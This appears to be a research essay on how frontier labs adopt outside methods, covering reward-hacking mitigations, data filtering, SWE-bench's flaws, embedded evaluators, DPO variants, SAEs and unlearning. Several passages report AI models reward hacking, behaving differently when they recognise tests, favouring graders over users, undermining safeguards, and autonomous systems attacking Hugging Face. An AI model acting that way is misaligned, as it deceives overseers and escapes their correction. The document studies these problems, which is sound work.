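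*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, October 2026) cited documentation for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models as evidence that these models still cheated. Its alternative to penalizing cheats is to confine what a model learns from detected ones to a separate set of weights, then delete those weights after training. This worked in small models, even against some cheats that the detector had missed. The team came from MATS, Stanford, the non-profit FAR AI and Anthropic, so the method will be another mixed case if Anthropic adopts it.

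By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Inoculation prompting is unlikely to explain this, because in Anthropic's experiment it limited the wider damage from learning to cheat but did not stop the cheating.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

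A lab can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. With inoculation, by contrast, the model still learns from the bad examples, and Tan and colleagues point out that the unwanted behaviour can return. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published the best-known outside work on filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025.

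"Deep Ignorance" tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep open-weight models from learning about biological weapons. The filter searched for documents with suspicious terms, then passed those documents to a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The study compared models with 6.9 billion parameters pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data.

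Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did not worsen their performance on unrelated ones. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, outperforming earlier post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to train it on the missing knowledge. The filter did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, such as text retrieved by a search tool.

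OpenAI was already filtering about 15 months before *Deep Ignorance* was published, so it cannot have taken the basic idea from that paper. Its gpt-oss documentation shows that the open models reused a filter from GPT-4o, which the company had released in May 2024.

Anthropic published its own filtering experiments later in August 2025. Its filter reduced a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, without a significant loss on other tasks. The two publications were less than two weeks apart, too little time to read the first, build a filter, pretrain models and test them, so by far the most likely explanation is that the two teams developed their methods independently.

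Labs already discard most of the text they collect, so a company worried about biological weapons would naturally think of discarding text about them as well. *Deep Ignorance* added a public, controlled test of how well the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge survive deliberate retraining. A lab could have used that result to justify keeping a filter or to improve one, but there is no documented case of either.

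Inoculation prompting is easier to trace than data filtering, because Anthropic adopted its unusual name along with the method and credited earlier work. If a lab copied the two-stage filter design from *Deep Ignorance*, outsiders would probably find out only if the lab told them.

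## Outside evaluations in release decisions and training

A lab can report a model's score on an outside test in a launch announcement, weigh the result when deciding whether to release the model, or train the model to do better on the test. Only the last use requires changing the model. Flaws in a test matter more in some of these uses than in others. A wrong score in an announcement misleads customers, but a wrong score in a release decision can put an unsafe model on the market, and a model trained on a flawed test may learn the flaw.

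### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, a coding test from a team based mainly at Princeton University, is the best-documented case. *SWE-bench* (October 2023) collects 2,294 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each problem is based on a report, called an issue, that the maintainers of one of 12 popular Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve it.

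One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user noticed that a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) does not return the solution 0 when p divides a. For example, the function should return 0 for x⁵ = 289 (mod 17), because 289 is 17 × 17. The model has to find the function and add the missing case.

A program grades the result by running two sets of tests that the model never sees. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it shows whether the edit broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Programmers on the 12 projects had already written the tests for their own purposes, so a university group could assemble thousands of tasks without having to write tests for them.

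The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

### Adoption and revision by OpenAI

OpenAI released its own version, SWE-bench Verified, on 13 August 2024, so adoption took at most ten months. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. In the framework, a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

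The original benchmark could make models look less capable than they were. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to solve, and some tests failed only because of the operating system or the version of Python. For a lab watching for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

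OpenAI says the revised test then became "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". The test is partly an outside evaluation, since university researchers built the tasks and a company chose which to keep.

The scores are hard to compare because test setups differ. A model needs software called a scaffold to open files and run commands, and a better scaffold can raise its score. The default leaderboard on the SWE-bench website uses the same environment for every model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a different setup, with 484 of the 500 problems and a scaffold that Epoch AI upgraded significantly in February 2026. A score in a launch announcement may come from another setup.

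### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, about 18 months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

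The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the model could not have known. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a model that fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task did not describe. In the SymPy task, for example, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the task describes only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and still failed.

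If no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The benchmark had little room left to measure improvement, even setting aside whether models had seen the answers.

The models had seen at least some of the tasks in training. The 12 projects are public, and many AI developers train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from the task's ID alone.

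GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its total score. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but that only a later version of the software had introduced. OpenAI did not estimate how many points such knowledge of later versions had added overall.

OpenAI's verdict deserves some suspicion, because a company that drops a benchmark also avoids being compared with its competitors on it. But OpenAI's examples are specific enough for others to check, and Epoch AI, which has also reviewed the benchmark, labels it "Flawed".

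OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%, so OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% are broken.

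At that rate, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

The SWE-bench team has moved on too. In May 2026 it released ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write useful software from scratch.

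### Outside evidence in release decisions

Developers say much more about a test's score than about how the test affected a decision. OpenAI says in general terms that outside assessments protect against "self-confirmation" and help inform its deployment decisions. Its use of SWE-bench Verified is better evidence because it connects a named test to a named risk level, though it doesn't show that any particular release depended on the result.

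METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, supplies a different kind of evidence. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of human working time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete about 86% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can keep running, so a model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or run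 overnight and fail.

The measure is attractive partly because it has no maximum score. METR can still run out of suitable tasks, however, because they must be long enough that the model sometimes fails, and somebody has to pay people to do them.

METR had estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 before it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025. METR states that it did not produce these estimates for the review, but that they informed its impression of what the models could do. Anthropic also gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The time horizons were therefore background for METR's judgment in the safety assessment, and there was no stated rule that a certain number of hours would block a release.

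METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published this conclusion on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. That was too late to affect decisions made in July, but the review could influence how Anthropic handled later models. Evaluators also work before release. For example, METR published a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

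Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing before release can come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. A misaligned model could, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo also points out that much depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which no test of the finished model can reveal. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the company Hugging Face. Apollo says the problem arose in development, long before the final version that outside testers usually receive.

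### Tests that shape training

SWE-bench could serve as a training environment with almost no changes. A program runs the tests and returns pass or fail, which is the kind of reward RLVR uses. The Princeton team fine-tuned a model, SWE-Llama, for the task. A developer can collect similar problems from other projects for training and keep the 500 official ones for measurement.

The audits show how flawed tests could harm training. If the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, reinforcement learning rewards the model for guessing what the tests require. If they check too little, it rewards incomplete repairs, a mild form of reward hacking. Such flaws distort a benchmark score, but when the tests are used for training, they can change how the model writes code for everyone who uses it.

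Outside evaluators have also tested the effects of safety training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as stress-testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing such behaviour. This work is more closely connected to training than a benchmark score is, because it tested whether a particular way of changing the model had worked. It is evidence of use in research but does not document adoption in a released model.

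Such tests can mislead because a model may recognize them. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of test scenarios before training and 1% afterwards. Training could have produced that drop by making the model act covertly a tenth as often in all situations, or by teaching it to recognize nine out of ten tests and behave well in those, while it still acts covertly 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real.

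Apollo's later work with OpenAI suggests that this is a practical concern. The two organisations found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen, and that models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A lab that trains against a test for covert behaviour therefore needs other tests that it keeps out of training, preferably ones that look like ordinary work. Even these may fail if the model learns to recognise general signs of being tested.

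### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

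*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

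OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations, each with its own subject. The table also includes METR's work at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Company | Subject | Documented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
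| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests rather than test a model themselves. If they find gaps, OpenAI could fix the tests for every later model.

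Goodfire's work has the most direct route into training. OpenAI describes it as monitoring and debugging training runs, with OpenAI's researchers using the findings to improve safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it makes Goodfire more useful as a source of methods than as an independent check. Anthropic's own staff already do similar work on model internals for its pre-release assessments.

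OpenAI's arrangement gives assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

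Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how a removal affects its conclusions.

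The value of these rights depends on how companies use them, and an early example is not encouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than a right to remove only the narrow categories it described in October.

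A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, including the removed details. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that they could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and repeated METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December.

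Companies have some reason for caution. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held a lab's training secrets would be a more tempting target. This risk is more a reason for METR to have good security than for companies to withhold evidence from a parliamentary committee.

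### Why labs adopt outside tests

Labs may adopt outside evaluations partly because trying one carries little risk. If a benchmark turns out to be useless, the lab can stop running it without having changed the model. As with probes, low risk only helps once a lab has a use for the method. By 2024, OpenAI needed a way to measure autonomy for its own framework.

OpenAI also had to commission thousands of expert reviews before it trusted the benchmark, then run further audits to find out why it had stopped working. A university supplied the idea and the raw tasks, and the lab paid for much of the quality control.

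Outsiders can also offer credibility, which a lab can't produce for itself. Customers can compare companies on a public benchmark, but they have little reason to believe a score on a private test that only the seller can run. For safety claims, credibility depends on whether the evaluator can disagree in public. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold are therefore better evidence of independence than favourable reviews. Apollo's position at OpenAI is more awkward, because it helped test the company's anti-scheming training and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their safeguards.

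Adoption also shortens how long a public benchmark stays useful, because developers optimize for it and its answers spread through the text that models train on. SWE-bench Verified went from a standard metric to a discarded one in a year and a half, and SWE-Bench Pro lasted less time than that as OpenAI's recommended replacement. Training methods don't degrade with use in this way. RMSNorm works as well as it did in 2019, however many labs use it.

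OpenAI suggests protecting public test sets with passwords and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find and exclude a dataset before training. It would prefer tests that experts write privately, as they did for its GDPval benchmark, but acknowledges that these take a lot of resources. University groups will find such tests harder to afford than collecting old GitHub issues. METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, can afford them much more easily.

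## Why similar outside methods were ignored

Labs adopted most of the methods traced so far, but those cases alone can't show why labs adopt a method. DPO was easy to try, for example, but so were many variants of it that few developers used. A better test is to compare adopted methods with similar ones that have no documented adoption. Missing documentation is still only weak evidence that labs ignored a method, because a closed lab may use it without saying so.

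### SLiC-HF and DPO

DPO's closest relative, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), came out slightly earlier in the same month, May 2023. Like DPO, it trains a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. All six authors worked at Google, a frontier developer, but the method that spread was DPO, which came from a university.

For each pair of answers, SLiC-HF minimizes

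loss = max(0, δ − ln P(chosen) + ln P(rejected)) − λ ln P(example)

P is the probability that the current model gives an answer, δ is a margin that the team set to 1, and λ is the weight of the last term. The first term raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one until the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as probable, then stops. The last term is ordinary training to imitate a good example answer. It keeps the model from drifting too far from the starting model, without requiring a copy of that model in memory.

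DPO instead measures how far each answer's probability has moved since training began. Suppose the starting model gives the rejected answer a log-probability of −20 and the chosen one −22. The first term of SLiC-HF's loss is then 3, and it falls to zero once the chosen answer has gained 3 on the rejected one and leads by 1. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 whatever the initial gap. The same gain of 3 lowers it only to 0.554 (with β = 0.1), so training continues to favor the chosen answer.

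SLiC-HF worked well in its own tests, which used summaries of Reddit posts. When people chose among four summaries of each of 100 posts, they preferred SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the human-written one 13%. A SLiC-HF model with 770 million parameters also won 66% of comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained with PPO. But the SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and at equal length the two models performed about equally well.

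Lambert hasn't said which factors held SLiC-HF back, but the paper suggests some likely ones. The best version was fairly complicated. The model first wrote eight summaries for each of about 123,000 posts, and then a separate ranking model with 11 billion parameters picked the winners. Smaller ranking models did not train reliably, while DPO needed no ranking model.

A simpler version of SLiC-HF trained directly on the human comparisons and took little more engineering than fine-tuning. According to the ranking model, its summaries beat the human-written ones 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best version. But this version's summaries kept getting longer during training without levelling off. It also still relied on the ranking model, which the team used to decide which checkpoint to keep.

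The choice of task probably also limited SLiC-HF's adoption. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on summarization, using Google's T5 models, when many open developers were trying to build chat assistants. The DPO paper included dialogue. Model size can't explain why SLiC-HF was ignored, because its largest model had 11 billion parameters and DPO's had 6 billion.

Two features that made SLiC-HF harder to try look sensible in hindsight. Its best version trained on answers the model had written itself, and its loss included an imitation term. Meta later brought DPO closer to SLiC-HF on both points for Llama 3. It is quite possible that SLiC-HF lost to DPO because it was less convenient in 2023, not because it produced worse models.

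### The variants of DPO

DPO's success inspired dozens of modified versions. IPO changes the loss to reduce overfitting, KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token instead of the total. If a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −80 and a 50-token answer has −50, the short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average (−0.8 versus −1.0).

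Comparisons of the variants don't agree on a winner:

- In *PORT* (2024), DPO solved 58.9% of the GSM8K word problems, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%), even after extensive tuning of each variant.
- In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ORPO did best on instruction following and mathematics when training started from base models. With chat-tuned starting models, the leader changed from test to test.
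- In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO scored within 0.05 points of each other at their best settings. DPO dropped sharply at slightly worse settings, while the other two held up better.

The last result gives a small team a good reason to choose SimPO, since the team may not be able to run a long search for settings. A large lab can search until DPO works well, and then it gains almost nothing by switching to SimPO.

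Even a real improvement would be hard to detect. Li estimated that the choice of loss function affected scores by about 1 point, compared with roughly 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size, though formatting problems probably inflate the last figure. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. If a variant were equally noisy, a lab would need about 80 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, which is not feasible for a large model.

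Lambert likewise considers the algorithm "far less important than the initial model and the data used". A lab was probably right to ignore most of the variants and work on its data.

Most of the variants also came too late to be of much use to labs. They date from 2024, and leading recipes began to drop DPO after R1's release in January 2025.

Most DPO variants were ignored, but a few reached released models. In his lecture on DPO, Lambert notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, combined DPO with a variant called binary classifier optimization. A month earlier, the start-up Liquid AI had used length-normalized DPO in its LFM2 models.

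### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into features without labelled examples. It converts the list of activations x into a much longer list f that contains mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimizes

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. A layer with 4,000 activations might become 60,000 features, of which about 50 are active for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as French text or a question mark. A probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples and detects only one concept. Anthropic and an outside group both published SAEs for language models in 2023, so the method has a mixed origin.

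Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in SAEs, and Google DeepMind once listed scaling them to larger models as one of the team's two main goals. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes how members of the team also improved the design.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to do better on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn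 accidental patterns.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the new datasets. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from them, it gave the harmful one the higher score about 99.9% of the time. Classifiers with five or more SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but not enough to match the probe.

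The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because they had helped improve the linear probe's training data. An SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such patterns from the data, which also stopped the probe from learning them. SAEs were useful for finding faults in a dataset even though they made worse classifiers.

The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, at least in the short term, and said that linear probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute. Besides this experiment, the decision drew on other groups' disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge, and on known flaws in the features themselves. Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

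Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who advised one of the inoculation prompting teams, disputed part of this reasoning, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than ordinary probes. In that case, the failure would show that the task did not need interpretability, rather than that SAEs were bad at it.

Marks saw more promise in using SAEs to remove a misleading cue when there are no labelled examples of it. One experiment removed gender information from a model that guessed people's professions from their biographies. But Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

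A member of the Google team replied that if SAEs were a major advance, finding uses for them should not be so difficult. This argument seems a reasonable basis for setting a lab's priorities, but it doesn't refute Marks's point about what the experiment measured.

Outside research supported the decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match the results that had made SAEs look promising. The two lead researchers did the work in a MATS programme led by Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early gains kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. One of those baselines was the attention probe, which Google later adapted for its Gemini work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs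 recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

Labs still used SAEs for some tasks that did not suit probes. Anthropic used them in 2026 to flag suspicious transcripts during Claude's training and to examine a model before release. The researchers did not know in advance exactly what they were looking for, so they could not simply label examples and train a probe.

### Unlearning and circuit breakers

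The comparison with RMU and circuit breakers is looser, because inoculation prompting stops an unwanted behavior from generalizing during training, while those methods try to stop a trained model from giving dangerous help.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out in March 2024. Its developers worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and several universities. RMU scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text while preserving them elsewhere. It minimizes

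‖a(dangerous) − c × u‖² + α × ‖a(ordinary) − a₀(ordinary)‖²

Here a is the current model's activations, a₀ is the original model's activations, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless target, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

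Researchers from the start-up Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety then introduced circuit breakers in June. Training changes the direction of the activations for harmful content, without using a random target. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the new and original directions, which is 1 at the start, when they are identical, and 0 when they are at right angles. A second term again protects ordinary behaviour.

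Both methods have weaknesses that would worry a lab:

- Further training can bring back much of the knowledge that RMU suppresses.
- Human attackers have got past circuit breakers in longer conversations.
- Either method can damage harmless abilities close to the dangerous ones, such as answering a student's questions about virology, or make the model refuse too often.

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the pretraining data also held up much better against retraining than earlier post-training safeguards did.

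A closed developer can also screen conversations with probes and classifiers instead of removing knowledge from the weights. It can update these filters without retraining the model and make exceptions for approved biologists, whereas removed knowledge is gone for every customer. Built-in resistance is more valuable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off an external filter.

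Labs were interested in the problem. In January 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of recommended research directions for outsiders, which included monitoring activations and unlearning dangerous information. Anthropic documented its own probes a year later. It is much less clear whether Anthropic or any other leading developer has used RMU or circuit breakers in a released model. A lab could use either as one of several safeguards without mentioning it, so it would be wrong to conclude that labs rejected them.

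### How an organization shapes its recipe

A method also has to fit the work of the teams that build a model. In a mid-2026 conversation on Interconnects, Lambert said that a company's organization chart very strongly influences its training recipe, though papers never spell out how. Multi-teacher distillation suits a large company with many separate teams, while a method that requires everyone to work on one long training run is harder to divide up.

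Dividing the work also causes problems. NVIDIA found that distillation worked less well when the teacher and student models had learned from different SFT data, which happened because its teams developed the models in parallel. Timbers said that recipes can collapse if a team changes too many things at once, and praised Microsoft for choosing a conservative recipe for MAI-Thinking-1. Even a new method that works therefore competes with every other change a lab wants to make to its next model.

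In-house methods face the same competition. NVIDIA developed Nemotron-Cascade, a method that trains a model on one subject after another. In a question-and-answer session for his course, Lambert said that NVIDIA had integrated it only "a bit" into the main Nemotron models.

The most detailed account of adding a research method to a full recipe comes from Ai2, which is not a frontier lab. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how Scott Geng's work on delta learning became part of OLMo 3. Geng started with a model that solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems. SFT on answers from a model of similar ability lowered this to 70.3%, and SFT on answers from a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the similar model's answers as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

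In the research version, Geng used two small models to write the answers and always chose the larger model's answer. The earlier Tülu 3 recipe had needed 22 models and GPT-4o as a judge. The final OLMo 3 data combined pairs chosen by model size with pairs that a judge picked from a pool of models, including some deliberately weak ones.

The team ran into several problems that the original research had not dealt with. The model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It scored better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more of them in use, which the team traced to a bias towards long answers. Larger training runs also had software faults that required changes to several low-level settings.

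Geng and Lambert also found that the best SFT model did not always lead to the best final model. Suppose SFT version A scores 60 and version B scores 62, but DPO raises A to 70 and B only to 65. A team responsible only for SFT would choose B, and the DPO team would then report a small gain. Someone would have to run DPO on both versions to discover that A was better. A lab can easily reject a useful method this way without anyone making an obvious mistake.

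It helped that Geng could work on these problems directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists Geng as an author. An outside group that only publishes a paper usually doesn't learn why its method failed in someone else's pipeline.

### Access to frontier models

Outsiders might also be at a disadvantage because they can't study the most advanced models. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong used a language model to rate how much the main result of each of 521 AI-safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 depended on frontier models. Of the 477 results the model could rate, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 157 (32.9%) benefited from stronger models, although the central finding also held in weaker ones.

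The scores are approximate. When the analyst checked ten by hand, five matched exactly and the other five were off by one level on a four-level scale. The conclusion that few results needed a frontier model held under different scoring instructions. The dataset leaves out unpublished work inside labs, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest.

Of the papers with known affiliations, 36% had at least one author from a frontier lab, but among the highly cited ones the share was 52%. About 30% of lab-affiliated papers were highly cited, compared with 16% of the rest. The difference could reflect better models and more computing power, or the attention a famous company attracts.

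These figures measure citations, not adoption, so they don't show that labs prefer methods from their own staff. They do make it unlikely that most outsiders fail to discover useful methods because they lack access to frontier models. Access matters more for showing that a method works in a particular lab's model. Geng could do that for OLMo 3, but a university group can't do it for Claude or Gemini.

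### Testing the explanations

The table compares five possible reasons for uptake with the three pairs of methods. The last column is the least certain, because labs may have used RMU or circuit breakers without saying so.

| Possible reason | DPO over SLiC-HF | Probes over SAEs as classifiers | Inoculation prompting over RMU and circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to try | Yes; DPO needed no ranking model | Yes; an SAE needs a large training run first | Yes; it only adds text to training prompts |
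| Fits existing code | Partly; direct SLiC-HF was also simple | Yes | Yes |
| Proof at scale | No; SLiC-HF's largest model was bigger | No; researchers had scaled SAEs to frontier models | No; neither founding paper tested reinforcement learning |
| Solves a problem the lab has | Same problem | Same problem | Partly; labs had both problems but other ways to limit dangerous help |
| Authors at the lab or moving there | No; SLiC-HF's authors were at Google | Unclear; the same people often knew both | Yes; Anthropic staff were co-authors |

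How easy a method is to try best explains which outside methods labs adopted, but it isn't a full explanation. Most DPO variants were as easy to try as DPO, but labs had little reason to use them because the gain was too small to notice. Being easy to try seems to get a method tested, after which it has to do visibly better than what the lab already has. SAEs didn't do visibly better as classifiers at Google, even though the team had already trained them.

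A method that fits a lab's existing code also takes less work to try, so it is hard to separate the effects of these two factors. Fit also doesn't explain why DPO was adopted more widely than the direct version of SLiC-HF, which needed about the same software. A more likely reason is that DPO trained stably on ready-made data.

Proof at scale explains least well why labs adopted some methods and ignored similar ones, which is surprising given how much it mattered for Muon. Muon may differ because it is an optimizer, and a failed optimizer can ruin an expensive pretraining run, whereas a lab can test a probe or a change to its training prompts in small experiments. Public proof probably matters most when a lab's own trial would be expensive.

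The problem a lab needs to solve explains the timing of adoption better than the choice of method. By the time labs needed monitoring that used little compute, both probes and SAEs were available. Similarly, DPO and SLiC-HF both offered a way to avoid PPO.

A lab can try an outside method sooner if it hires the researcher behind it, but researchers don't necessarily keep working on their old method after they move. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of the outside group's 2023 paper on SAEs, then joined Anthropic and became the first author of both its papers on probes that need little compute. Joshua Engels similarly went from the outside study of SAEs to the Gemini probes. Both had worked on SAEs long enough to know their weaknesses, and that knowledge may have been as useful to the labs as a new method.
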